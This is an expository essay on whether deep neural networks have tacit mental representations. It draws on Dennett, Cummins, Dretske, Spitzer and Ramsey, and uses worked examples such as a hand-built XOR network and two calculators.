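# Do deep neural networks have tacit mental representations?

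## The question and the ideas it depends on

A mental representation is an internal state that stands for something, as a person's thought about yesterday's party stands for the party. Much of cognitive science rests on the idea that people and animals deal with the world by having and manipulating such states. A deep neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in successive layers. It learns from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Such networks recognise faces, translate documents, write software and carry on conversations. They often behave as if they followed a rule, such as a rule of grammar, although the program contains no list of rules. Tacit representation is philosophers' term for know-how that is built into the way a system works and is never retrieved as a stored item.

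Whether deep neural networks have tacit mental representations depends on three questions. Is anything inside a trained network a representation? If so, are any of these representations tacit? If so, can a tacit representation be mental when the system has no consciousness and there is no person the representation could belong to?

A "no" to any part of the question makes the whole answer "no", and people see difficulties in different parts. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) objects to the first part. It argues that a state represents something only if there is a reason to say the state is supposed to indicate that thing, even when the thing is not causing it. On this view, a feed-forward network, in which signals run only from input to output, offers no such reason. If it responds to wrinkles in a picture of a face, it has only indicated wrinkles. *What Do Large Language Models Know?*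 (2025) sees the difficulty in a later part. Networks do not look rules up in a database, as older expert systems did, but saying that they merely conform to rules leaves out too much, so the paper proposes a notion in between. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) survey what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation" and find several senses in which networks have representations. They add that a system could plausibly have representations in all of those senses and still lack a mind.

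The question is also a conditional one, about what else could be true of the networks if they are not conscious. Whether they are conscious is a separate dispute, and the three questions can be answered without settling it.

### Content, vehicle and error

The content of a representation is what it is about, or how it presents things. Dienes and Perner, in *The Many Problems of Representation*, give the example of a birthday party that happened yesterday. The thoughts "my party was yesterday" and "my party happened a week ago" refer to the same party but have different contents, and only the first is true. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. When a teacher writes a sentence on a blackboard, the vehicle is the chalk on the board, and writing the same sentence in ink would change the vehicle but not the content. Misrepresentation occurs when a representation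 is wrong about what it stands for. For example, someone who sees a white wall lit by a hidden red lamp and thinks the wall is red misrepresents its color.

The possibility of error matters because it separates representation from correlation, which is everywhere. The number of rings in a tree stump correlates with the tree's age, so a forester can work out the age from the rings. But nothing in the tree reads the rings, as Martínez points out in *Mental Representation* (2025), and it is awkward to say that they represent anything to the tree.

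Baker and colleagues describe a loose sense of "representation", common in machine learning, in which any internal state that carries information about a thing represents that thing. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents excitement, and the inner layers of a network automatically represent its input. But the loose sense gives us no way to identify mistakes. A person who puts on glasses with prisms that flip the image will reach to the left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that the visual system has misrepresented where the object is, yet its states carry as much information about the scene as they did before. If carrying information were enough, networks would trivially contain representations, so the dispute is about stricter senses, in which a state can be wrong. Even in a stricter sense, showing that a state is a representation is different from working out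 its content, and according to Martínez, many theorists treat the two tasks as fairly independent.

### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality", which in this sense has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. A photograph of a party is about the party because people see the party in it. Its intentionality is derived, since it comes from the people who use the photograph. Original intentionality, which some writers call intrinsic, is aboutness that a state has in its own right and not because someone interprets it. The usual example is a thought, since a person can think about a party without anyone interpreting the neural activity in their head. Routledge's *Speech acts and intentionality* summarises the philosopher John Searle's view that the meaning of words derives from the more basic intentionality of minds and brains.

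A language model is a deep network that produces text for people to read, so one may well suspect that any aboutness it has comes from its readers. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality to language models. It defines derived intentionality as aboutness that outside agents, users or interpretive practices attribute to a system, and it allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. These definitions alone do not settle whether a language model's aboutness is derived, because they do not rule out intrinsic intentionality in a machine.

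Some philosophers reject the contrast. Daniel Dennett attacked it in "The Myth of Original Intentionality", which seems to conclude that human beings have no original intentionality either. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that Dennett's discussion does not establish this for the contents of thoughts. If people have no original intentionality, then a network's lack of it cannot make the network's states different in kind from theirs.

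### Two things that "conscious" can mean

*On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along. There was something it was like to hear it, which Block calls phenomenal consciousness. Only at noon did the noise become available for reasoning, for deciding to shut the window and for complaining about it. Block calls this availability access consciousness.

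The supposition that networks are not conscious concerns phenomenal consciousness. A network without it might still have access consciousness, because Block defines access consciousness by what a content is available for, and a machine might meet that definition. Block imagines a robot that is computationally identical to a person but has a silicon brain that supports no experience. The robot would have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. Block thinks this case is conceptually possible but concedes that this is very controversial.

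Integrated information theory implies that many neural networks are not conscious. It ties consciousness to a quantity called Φ, which measures how far a system works as an integrated whole, and Φ is zero for a purely feed-forward network. *Consciousness* (2014), which sets out the theory's consequences, describes such networks as zombies that perform their tasks unconsciously. It adds that if a computation has a time limit, any network with feedback has a feed-forward counterpart, usually much larger, that approximates the same outputs for the same inputs. On this theory, then, behaviour could never be a final test of consciousness. Many functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, would say instead that a machine that matched human behaviour in every circumstance had to count as conscious.

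The conditional question is worth asking even for people who have made up their minds on that. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that language models have rich internal representations but lack phenomenal consciousness and unified beliefs or intentions. Even if all of that is correct, it remains open whether the representations belong to a mind in any sense or are like the marks on a map.

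### How a deep network works

The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes a network as a chain of functions, each applied to the result of the one before:

f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x)))

Each function is a layer. It takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, with one number for each unit. The number of layers is the network's depth, hence the "deep" in deep learning. The last layer is the output layer, and the layers before it are hidden layers.

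The number that a unit takes on while the network processes a particular input is the unit's activation. To get it, the unit multiplies each incoming number by a connection strength, or weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a simple function g:

a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training sets the weights and biases. It usually starts from random values, runs examples through the network, and computes the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the procedure over many examples.

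One training step with a single weight shows the arithmetic. Suppose a unit only multiplies its input by w, where w is 0.5, the input is 2 and the desired output is 3. The unit gives 1, and the squared error is 4. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2, which is −8, so raising w slightly will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, w goes up by 0.4 to 0.9. The output is now 1.8, and the squared error has fallen to 1.44. Training a large language model makes the same kind of adjustment to billions of weights at once. No one enters a rule of grammar at any stage, so if the finished weights embody one, it is because weights of that sort made the loss smaller.

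After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. When a language model processes two different sentences, the same weights act on both, and the difference between the two runs lies in the activations. (Descriptions of language models often mention "attention weights". The network computes these afresh for each input, so in the present terms they are activations.)

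Activation patterns and weights are both candidates for representation. According to Dienes and Perner, psychologists naturally think of activation patterns as representations, because they think of a representation as something that is active or not, and they sometimes regard weights as non-representational. Dienes and Perner disagree about the weights. On their view, a pattern of weights represents a lasting statistical regularity if learning has made the weights fit that regularity and other parts of the network rely on the fit to work properly. Such a pattern can also misrepresent the regularity. Activations change from one input to the next, so any know-how that persists has to be in the weights and in the way the units connect, and that is where to look for tacit representation.

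### A network small enough to check by hand

The course chapter *Breaking Through* describes a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). It outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. It has two hidden units, h1 and h2, and every unit uses the step function, which gives 1 if the number put into it is zero or more and gives 0 otherwise:

- h1 = step(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
- h2 = step(x1 + x2 − 1.5)
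- output = step(h1 − h2 − 0.5)

With both inputs off, the sum x1 + x2 is 0, which is too low to turn on either hidden unit, so the output is step(−0.5), or 0. With one input on, the sum is 1, which turns on h1 but not h2, so the output is step(0.5), or 1. With both inputs on, the sum is 2, which turns on both hidden units. The output unit subtracts h2 from h1, so the two cancel and the output is again step(−0.5), or 0.

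| Inputs that are on | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 − 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The activation of h1 varies with the input and is 1 whenever at least one input is on. The activation of h2 is 1 only when both are on. If anything in this network represents a fact about the current input, these activations and the output are reasonable candidates.

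The whole network consists of six weights, each 1 or −1, and three biases. None of these nine numbers has the rule "give 1 when exactly one input is on" as its content, and no unit looks the rule up. The output unit's activation reflects whether exactly one input is on in the present case, not the general rule. A program that stored the table above and searched it for the matching row would give the same four answers by reading them from the table, whereas the network has only an arrangement of units that works as the rule requires.

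Error is hard to find in such a small system. As long as the parts work, h1 is never wrong about x1 and x2. But suppose that each input comes from a switch that is on when a door is open, and that one switch sticks on while both doors are shut. Then h1 is 1, and the nine numbers don't determine whether it is wrong about the doors or right about the switches.

A person chose the toy network's weights, whereas a real network gets its weights through training. Gradient descent doesn't work on the toy because the step function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so the slope of the loss is almost always zero. Networks that learn by gradient descent use functions with usable slopes. *Breaking Through* recounts that researchers in 1969 could design a network like the toy by hand but had no broadly effective way to train hidden layers. Backpropagation, an efficient method for computing the slopes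 layer by layer, appeared in Paul Werbos's thesis in 1974 and became popular in 1986. How a network gets its weights matters for derived intentionality because the toy's designer had the rule "exactly one" in mind, whereas the engineers who train a language model may have no idea what rules its weights embody.

### Which evidence bears on which question

Observing a network's behaviour is the least informative way to learn what is inside it. *Breaking Through* also gives a second network for the same task, in which h2 is on unless both inputs are on, and the output unit adds the hidden units instead of subtracting. The two networks give the same output for all four input combinations, so no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish them from each other or from the stored table. Behaviour matters more to philosophers who think that having beliefs is largely a matter of behaving as one would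 predict from those beliefs.

Experiments can help determine whether a network contains representations and whether any of them are tacit. Researchers can train a probe, a small model that reads a property off the activations, or they can intervene, changing activations or weights and watching the output. Suppose the toy network had a third hidden unit that copied x1 but had a weight of zero on its connection to the output. A probe would read x1 off that unit perfectly, but no change to the unit would affect the output. By contrast, forcing h2 to 0 while both inputs are on changes the output from 0 to 1, the correct answer when only one input is on. Baker and colleagues distinguish states that merely carry information, states that carry it in a usable form, and states that the system actually uses. At a conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster which of these they had in mind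 when thinking about representations and which they used in their publications. Some thought in terms of actual use but published on usable information; nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it is a reason to check which of the three has been shown when a paper reports a "representation".

No probe or intervention can show that a state is mental, because that depends on what makes any state mental. Arguments about consciousness and experiments on people both bear on that question. Patients with damage to the visual cortex can sometimes guess correctly about things they say they cannot see, which suggests that a human brain can represent without experience. But these patients are conscious people, and the representations are states of parts of them (philosophers call such states subpersonal), so applying the result to a system with no person in it requires a further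 argument. Analysis of concepts bears on all three questions, because experiments can count for or against an answer only once it is clear what would count as representing, as tacit and as mental. It can also connect the questions. If original intentionality requires consciousness, as some philosophers argue, then a network that is not conscious has no states that are about anything in their own right.

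## What makes a representation tacit

The case for tacit know-how starts from the claim that a system can't follow every rule by reading a stored statement of it. The system can read and apply a statement rightly or wrongly, so reading and applying need a rule too. If the system followed that rule by reading another statement, it would need a further rule for reading that one, and so on. It would have to read endlessly many statements before it did anything.

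In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a tortoise accepts two premises: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But it will not accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept another premise (C), "if A and B are true, Z must be true". The tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z, because nobody has yet granted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It can repeat this objection for every premise Achilles adds. Drawing a conclusion is therefore something a reasoner has to do, in addition to accepting premises.

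Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, used the problem against the doctrine that an action is clever or skilful only because an inner act of considering propositions accompanies it. In Ryle's version, a pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil can accept that as well and still not see that the conclusion follows. The blog post *Ryle's Lewis Carroll Argument* (2012) notes that this is close to Carroll's argument but not quite the same. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives the everyday example of following an instruction manual. To do this, a person has to know how to use a screwdriver and how to apply instructions, and if every skill needed a manual, these skills would need one too.

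The regress shows that some skills must work without instructions. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) reports that even Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who hold that thinking is the manipulation of explicit inner symbols, accept that some of the rules for manipulating them must be hardwired. But the regress doesn't show which skills these are, or whether they are representations. Ryle himself concluded that knowing how is logically prior to knowing that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns that putting the dispute in terms of mental representations begs the question against him. Daniel Dennett's idea that a system *tacitly represents* the rules it follows without reading therefore needs a separate defence.

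### Dennett's three styles

In "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982), Dennett looks at how computers represent things in order to ask how people do, and distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representation.

A system explicitly represents some information only if it has a physically structured object, such as a formula or a string of symbols, in the functionally relevant place. The object must have an interpretation, and the system must have a mechanism for reading it. A computer with "2 + 2 = 4" engraved on the inside of its case does not thereby explicitly represent that sum, because nothing in the machine reads the engraving.

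Information is implicit if it follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears". The system implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up. Information can be implicit even if the system could never derive it. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, calls implicit information "potentially explicit" if the system could derive it with its own resources.

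Dennett illustrates tacit representation with a pocket calculator, asking in which of the three ways it represents the truths of arithmetic. The calculator explicitly represents the question, the answer and various interim results. But it has no entry for "2 + 2 = 4", so it does not represent that truth explicitly, and it has no axioms from which the truth would follow, so it does not represent it implicitly either. Its circuits simply work in accordance with arithmetic. Spitzer generalises from this case, defining a tacit representation as the structure that gives a system some competence, which is physically present in the system but not consulted by it.

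Dennett admits that "tacit" has received "only an impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning that he has defined it by pointing to examples. Chandler objects that the examples look like different kinds of thing, and that Dennett does not say whether a system believes what it tacitly represents, wants it, or stands in some other relation to it.

### Two calculators

Imagine two calculators that add single digits. The first stores a table of 100 entries, one for each pair of digits from 0 to 9. When someone types 2 + 2, the calculator looks up that pair and outputs the 4 stored there.

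The second circuit, which has no table, adds in binary, where 2 is 10 and 4 is 100. It works column by column from the right, as people do on paper. To add 2 and 2, it first adds 0 + 0 in the right-hand column and gets 0. In the next column, 1 + 1 gives 10, so it puts down 0 and carries 1 into the third column, which makes the result 100. The toy network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is on can add the two digits in a single column. Its output is the digit to put down, and its hidden unit h2, which is on only when both inputs are on, is the digit to carry.

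| Style | Calculator with a table | Calculator with an adding circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The question, the answer and 100 entries such as "2 + 2 = 4" | The question, the answer and the carried digits |
| Implicit | What follows from the entries, such as that 2 + 2 and 3 + 1 have the same sum | What follows from the numbers it holds at the moment, such as that the answer is even |
| Tacit | How to find an entry and copy it | How to add |

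The first calculator still needs tacit know-how to use its table. It could store instructions for using the table, but then it would need to know how to use those instructions, which is the tortoise's problem again.

When both calculators work properly, they give the same answers to all 100 questions, but they fail in different ways. If someone changes the table's entry for 2 + 2 to 5, only that sum comes out wrong. If a fault stops the circuit from carrying, every sum that needs a carry comes out wrong. For example, 2 + 2 gives 0 and 3 + 1 gives 2, though 2 + 1 still gives 3. (Martin Davies's test for tacit knowledge of a rule relies on this sort of difference. It requires one internal state to be responsible for all the transitions the rule describes.) Extending the calculators to numbers up to 99 would take 9,900 more entries in the table but only three more columns in the circuit.

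Many people combine the two, knowing single-digit sums by heart and working out longer ones by carrying. A trained network might combine them too, so there may be no single answer to how it represents addition or grammar.

### What people cannot say

Outside this debate, "tacit knowledge" usually means knowledge we can't put into words, as in Michael Polanyi's 1967 argument that we usually know more than we can say. *Knowledge, Explicit vs Implicit* (Kirsh, 2009) describes a similar distinction in the scientific study of mind, where explicit knowledge is what suitable questions can draw out of someone, what can become conscious and what the person can put into words, and implicit knowledge is the rest.

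Knowledge is tacit in Polanyi's sense if a person cannot report it, whereas Dennett's sense concerns how a system works. A driving instructor who can describe exactly how to change gear has no tacit knowledge of it in Polanyi's sense, but does not consult the description while driving. Similarly, a language model can produce a correct statement of the rule that English verbs agree with their subjects, but this does not show that it reads any such statement when it makes a verb agree.

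"Tacit" also does not mean "unconscious". Steiner argues that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a representation to be explicit, implicit or tacit. The human visual system processes a lot of information that never becomes conscious, and Steiner thinks much of it is explicit because identifiable neural states carry it. Steiner's other examples include priming and, more debatably, blindsight. All of these are cases of explicit content without awareness, so they are good evidence that a representation can be explicit and unconscious, but weaker evidence that one could be conscious without being explicit.

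Some theorists tie explicitness to consciousness. O'Brien and Opie hold that stable patterns of activation are enough for conscious experience. Steiner objects that the light receptors of the retina have stable patterns of which we are unaware. If Steiner is right, we cannot infer whether a deep network's representations are explicit or tacit from the assumption that the network is not conscious.

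### Kirsh's challenge

Our ordinary idea of explicitness probably comes from words on a page. A word has a definite place and a definite meaning, keeps that meaning when someone moves it, and is immediately available to a reader who knows the language. In a 1990 paper, which both Steiner and Chandler discuss, Kirsh argued against applying this whole picture to minds. Kirsh thought explicitness depends mostly on how quickly a system can get at the information and use it. He proposed that access must take constant time, meaning that it takes no longer as the representation gets bigger.

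Binary numbers illustrate this challenge. The last digit is enough to tell whether a binary number is even, however long the number is, but telling whether it is divisible by three requires going through all of its digits. By Kirsh's test, only the first answer is explicit, even though the same digits determine both answers and are equally visible in both cases.

Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin took the idea further and dropped the requirement of a separate physical token. On their view, knowledge spread over a network's weights is explicit if the network can easily use it in a variety of ways. Much of what looks tacit in a deep network would then be explicit. Steiner objects that this confuses being accessible with being accessed. Their view also has the odd result that information in a specialised part of the visual system, cut off from the rest of the mind, could not be explicit no matter how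 clearly some state there carried it.

Steiner defines a content as explicit in a system at a given time if a distinct physical structure's occurrence at that time has the function of carrying that content. Two such structures can share some of their units but not all. Weights usually fail this test because the same connections store many contents at once, although Steiner insists that those contents can still affect what the network does. This account fits deep networks fairly well, since their weights persist while their activations are temporary.

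However, a representation can fail to be explicit in Steiner's sense without being tacit in Dennett's. Suppose a language model's weights store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and a question about France produces an activation pattern with that content. This looks more like retrieving an item than exercising a skill, even though no single weight stores the fact. Finding knowledge in the weights is therefore not enough to show that it is tacit.

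### Features and what produces them

Researchers who study the insides of language models often look for "features", directions in activation space that stand for something, such as Arabic text. Such a feature is a candidate for explicit representation. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* uses Dennett's distinction to argue that even a very long catalogue of features could leave out much of what a network represents. For example, a network might explicitly represent the rule for how knights move, or it might instead have a collection of circuits and heuristics that together get knight moves right.

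The regress applies here too. Saying that a network recognises Arabic with an "Arabic feature" only begins to explain how it does so. One network's Arabic feature might respond to the letters of the alphabet and another's to grammar, and the interesting difference would lie in the connections leading to the feature. A later review of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* puts the objection more bluntly: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, how does the feature understand the concept?

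The post's most striking example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers one move to another because a very deep search found better expected results after the first. Perhaps only the system as a whole represents the reasons for that choice. The case is not a clean one, however, because the values of the positions reached during the search are explicit interim results, like the calculator's carried digits, and programmers put the search procedure around the network. The example shows that a system can have tacit know-how, but not that training put any into the weights. The regress is a better argument that training did. A network's weights must produce whatever features it has and turn them into an output, and the network does not read instructions for doing so.

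### A queen that comes out early

So far we have called this know-how "representation" for convenience. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) accepts nearly everything Dennett says about it except the name. He starts from Dennett's story about a chess program's designer, who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program meant "I should get my queen out early".

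Cummins first sets aside the possibility that the program contains no such sentence but the running system constructs one, for example by following a rule to deploy whichever piece currently has the highest rating. In that case, the representation would be explicit. If the system never constructs such a sentence, the information could still be present in several ways.

A tacit representation could lie in the order in which the system does things. Cummins imagines a program for finding faults in circuits that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When the program reaches the capacitor check, it has the information that the power supply is working, although no symbol in its memory represents this. Cummins calls this control-implicit information. A chess program might similarly consider its lowest-rated pieces first and move on to the queen only if it finds no good move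 with the others. If its test for a good move favours aggression, which is hard to achieve early in a game, it will keep reaching the queen too soon.

It could also lie partly in the surroundings, in which case Cummins calls it domain-implicit. Directions to a house might consist only of left turns, right turns and landmarks. They don't include the house's location, and no one could infer it from them without a map or a walk. But a visitor who follows them and ends up at the bus depot can fairly complain that the information was wrong. In the chess case, the program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit by forcing its queen out early. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out early would then be the opponent's goal.

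Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that the machine then thinks it should deploy its queen early, although this seems the best case for saying so. The programmer believed that the queen should come out early, but the machine only executes the instruction. It can use its representations of the pieces' positions as premises in reasoning, but it cannot use the instruction as a premise or weigh evidence against it. Cummins takes both abilities to be necessary for knowledge or belief.

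A complication is that a computer usually stores its program in memory. Cummins answers that the stored program is a representation for the interpreter, the software that reads and runs it, and not for the chess system. If engineers built the same program into hardware, nothing would represent it. Similarly, when a deep network runs on an ordinary computer, its weights are numbers in a file. The software that runs the network reads them, but this does not make them representations for the network.

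### Planets, rubber bands and rats

Cummins compares executing an instruction to the way a rubber band "represents" the rule that it should stretch when pulled. This comparison is a problem for Dennett because planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, yet nobody wants to say that planets tacitly represent those laws. A defender of tacit representation has to explain why a calculator tacitly represents the rules it follows if a planet does not.

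Chandler answers by appealing to function. A calculator's circuits are for giving correct sums, whereas a planet's motion is not for anything. For Chandler, an organism tacitly believes that a condition holds if one of its traits can perform its function only when the condition holds and nothing in the organism checks for it. A frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing, for example, tacitly believes that such things are mostly edible, because snapping gets it fed only if they are. Chandler similarly defines tacit desire by what a trait is for, and suggests that the chess program tacitly wants its queen out early. That seems wrong for at least some of Cummins's versions of the program. If the queen comes out early only as an accidental effect of a badly tuned test for good moves, then nothing in the program is for bringing it out early.

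Fred Dretske proposed a stricter condition, that a tacit belief must connect states that already represent things. Chandler thinks Dennett would reject this condition. For example, a hungry rat might learn to press a lever when a red light flashes. Something in the rat stands for the light, and something stands for its need for food, but no separate state means "pressing the lever brings food". Dretske is willing to say that the rat tacitly believes this, because the belief connects the other two states. Planets don't meet the condition because they have no states that represent things. If we adopt this condition, a deep network's weights can tacitly represent something only if its activations already represent something.

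### Spitzer's defence

Spitzer argues that tacit representations are representations, using two conditions that Dretske sets for any representation. First, the state must carry information about what it represents, which it does, roughly, if the presence of that thing reliably causes the state. Second, the state must have the *function* of carrying that information, which it may get from natural selection, learning or design. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because smoke doesn't have that function.

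Spitzer says that a system with know-how meets the first condition because it contains information about how to do something. A swimmer who learns to do a flip-turn, for example, gains information about how to do one, and the structures responsible for the skill carry that information. The calculator's circuits meet the second condition because engineers designed them to do arithmetic. Spitzer extends the argument to the female cricket, which finds a mate using a breathing tube that transmits the song of her own species especially well. Clark had cited the cricket as an animal that manages without internal representations, but Spitzer counts the relevant features of her body as a tacit representation of how to find a mate, and says that evolution gave them their function.

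The weak point is what "information" means. Dretske's account first explains it as causal dependence, which does not fit the calculator. Its circuits stay the same from one sum to the next, and arithmetic never changes, so the circuits cannot vary with arithmetic. Spitzer instead relies on an admittedly vague everyday sense, which Dretske had also used, in which something carries information about a subject if one could learn about the subject from it. The circuits meet this condition because an engineer could learn how to add by studying them. But planets also carry information about Kepler's laws in this sense, since astronomers learned the laws by studying planets.

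The phrase "information about how to" also comes close to assuming the conclusion. People who deny that skills are representations will not accept that learning a flip-turn consists of acquiring information. Learning it also strengthens certain muscles, but we do not say that a stronger muscle contains information about swimming.

If almost everything carries information in the everyday sense, then the function requirement has to rule out the things that aren't representations, and Spitzer applies it too quickly. For example, a locksmith can learn a lot about a lock from its key, and the key has a function, but that function is to open the lock, not to carry information about it. Similarly, engineers designed the calculator's circuits to add, but Spitzer needs a further argument to show that they also designed them to carry information about adding.

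Deep networks support Spitzer's case better than the calculator does, at least on the first condition. If a network is trained on French text, its weights come to suit French grammar, whereas training on English would have made them suit English. The weights depend on something that could have been otherwise, so they carry information in Dretske's causal sense. They can also fit the language badly, as the directions to the house do when someone moves the parked car that served as a landmark. But a key cut for one lock fits another badly too, and we don't call that a false statement about the lock. To answer this objection, a defender of tacit representation needs to say what treating the weights as representations adds to an account of how they work. William Ramsey thinks it adds nothing and rejects the notion of tacit representation altogether.

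## The argument that tacit representation explains nothing

William Ramsey objects that "representation" has come to mean almost anything inside a system that affects what the system does. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he asks us to imagine a purely mechanical account of some mental ability, in which internal parts go into particular states when particular inputs arrive. Many cognitive scientists would say that those states represent the inputs, and that the machinery as a whole implicitly represents how to do the task. If they are right, no account of the mind could avoid representations, so saying that an account contains them would be uninformative.

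Ramsey compares this with a biologist who claims to have found a pump in some organ but, when asked how the pump works, says only that it absorbs a certain chemical. A pump has to move something from one place to another, so the biologist has described a sponge. Tonneau (2011) points out in *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book, that the word "pump" would then be false as well as useless.

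### The job description challenge

Ramsey's job description challenge is to say what a state does in a system that makes it a representation. The state's content has to be relevant to the state's effects. For a map, the answer is easy, because people read maps and act on what they read. A theory of the mind can't give this answer for brain states, because an inner reader would need a mind of its own, which the theory would then have to explain.

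An answer can also be too weak. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and then behaves in a way that depends on Y. Ramsey objects that his digestion sometimes takes a cold beer as input and then behaves in a way that depends on what else he has eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer would designate that other food.

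The challenge is to explain how a state works as a representation. This differs from the problem of content, which is to explain why a state is about one thing and not another. A compass needle indicates magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north. Someone could understand this dependence without knowing that travellers use the needle to find their way. Ramsey thinks cognitive scientists can put off explaining content, but they have no reason to call a state a representation if they can't explain how it works as one.

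Ramsey doesn't define representation, because he thinks our ordinary idea of it is too varied for a definition. He looks at what a theory says a state does and asks whether we would naturally recognise that as representing, which he admits is a judgement call. To show why a scientific term should respect our ordinary idea, he imagines someone with a "representational theory of diseases" who uses the word "representation" for viruses and bacteria. These explain illness, but not *as representations*. Similarly, a network's weights could explain everything the network does even if it didn't help to think of them as representing something.

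### Four notions of representation

Ramsey finds four notions of representation in cognitive science and accepts two of them.

| Notion | What would make a state a representation | Example | Ramsey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output | It passes between the steps of a larger task that is itself about something | An interim result in a multiplication | Genuine |
| Structural | It is part of an internal model that the system uses in place of the thing modelled | A family tree | Genuine |
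| Receptor | It reliably responds to some condition, and perhaps has the function of doing so | A cell in a frog's eye that fires at small, dark, moving things | Not genuine |
| Tacit | It disposes the system to behave in the right way | The weights of a trained network | Not genuine |

To multiply 23 by 57, a machine might work out 23 × 7 = 161 and 23 × 50 = 1,150, then add the results to get 1,311. Combining its intermediate states counts as a step in this multiplication only if those states represent 161 and 1,150. This is the input-output notion of representation. According to Tonneau, Ramsey later doubts whether such states really play a representational role.

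*Where is Cognitive Science Heading?* (Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez, 2009) describes two toy cars that Ramsey uses to contrast the structural and receptor notions of representation. Both cars get round a bend in a walled track. Car A has a rod at each front corner, and when a wall pushes a rod in, a motor steers the car away from that wall. Car B has a rudder that runs along a groove of the same shape as the track, and the rudder's movements turn the front wheels. Car A's rods only pass on a push, but Ramsey thinks it natural to say that Car B's groove stands in for the track, as a map would, although nobody in the car reads it.

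Dretske would answer that a receptor is a representation if its function is to respond as it does. As Tonneau recounts, Ramsey replies that designers put a firing pin in a gun because it responds to the trigger, yet the pin doesn't represent anything. And if he tells the time by a tree's shadow, he uses the shadow as a representation, but if he plants the tree for its shade, he doesn't, even though he still exploits the way the shadow depends on the sun's position.

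Ramsey associates the two notions he accepts with classical theories, which treat thinking as manipulating symbols according to rules. He associates the two he rejects with neural networks and much of neuroscience. He concludes that cognitive science is drifting back towards behaviourism while still talking about representations.

### The case against the tacit notion

In *Tacit representation and its problems* (2007), a later chapter of the same book, Ramsey says that the tacit notion is hard to define because it covers such a range of structures. What they share is a close link between a system's dispositions and the knowledge that people ascribe to it. The argument against the notion goes roughly like this:

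1. A state is a representation only if its standing for something helps to explain what it does in the system.
2. To say that a system tacitly represents how to do something is to say that its internal structure disposes it to do that thing.
3. Every disposition has a cause of this kind. A vase breaks when something hits it because of how its material holds together, and a rock rolls downhill because of its shape and weight.
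4. We can explain how these structures cause these dispositions without supposing that the structures stand for anything.
5. If causing a disposition were enough for representing, then a vase would represent the fact that it breaks when hit, and a rock would know how to roll downhill.
6. Vases and rocks do no such thing, so causing a disposition is not enough, and the tacit notion supplies nothing further.
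7. So it explains nothing to call a network's weights representations on the ground that they dispose it to give the right outputs.

A defender of tacit representation will probably reject step 2. They can require, as Chandler does, that the structure have a function, which excludes the rock because rolling is not its function. But this requirement doesn't exclude another of Ramsey's examples, a photocopier that collates pages. Engineers designed it to collate, and it does so without looking up instructions, much like Dennett's calculator. Yet we could explain how it collates by describing the rollers and trays, without mentioning what any of them represents.

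Anyone who ascribes tacit representations to the calculator must therefore ascribe them to the photocopier too or say how it differs. The most promising difference is that the calculator's circuits turn representations of two numbers into a representation of their sum, whereas the photocopier only moves paper. Dretske likewise requires a tacit belief to connect states that already represent things. Content then has a place in the explanation, because we can't say what the adding circuit achieves without mentioning numbers. But that content belongs to the states the circuit works on, and Ramsey can still ask what we gain by ascribing content to the circuit as well.

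Gualtiero Piccinini's blog review, *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, questions every other premise of Ramsey's argument but agrees with him about tacit representation. However, Piccinini describes tacit representation as representation without vehicles. On Spitzer's definition, the vehicle of a tacit representation is the structure that produces the skill, so Spitzer would not have to give up anything to reject representation without vehicles.

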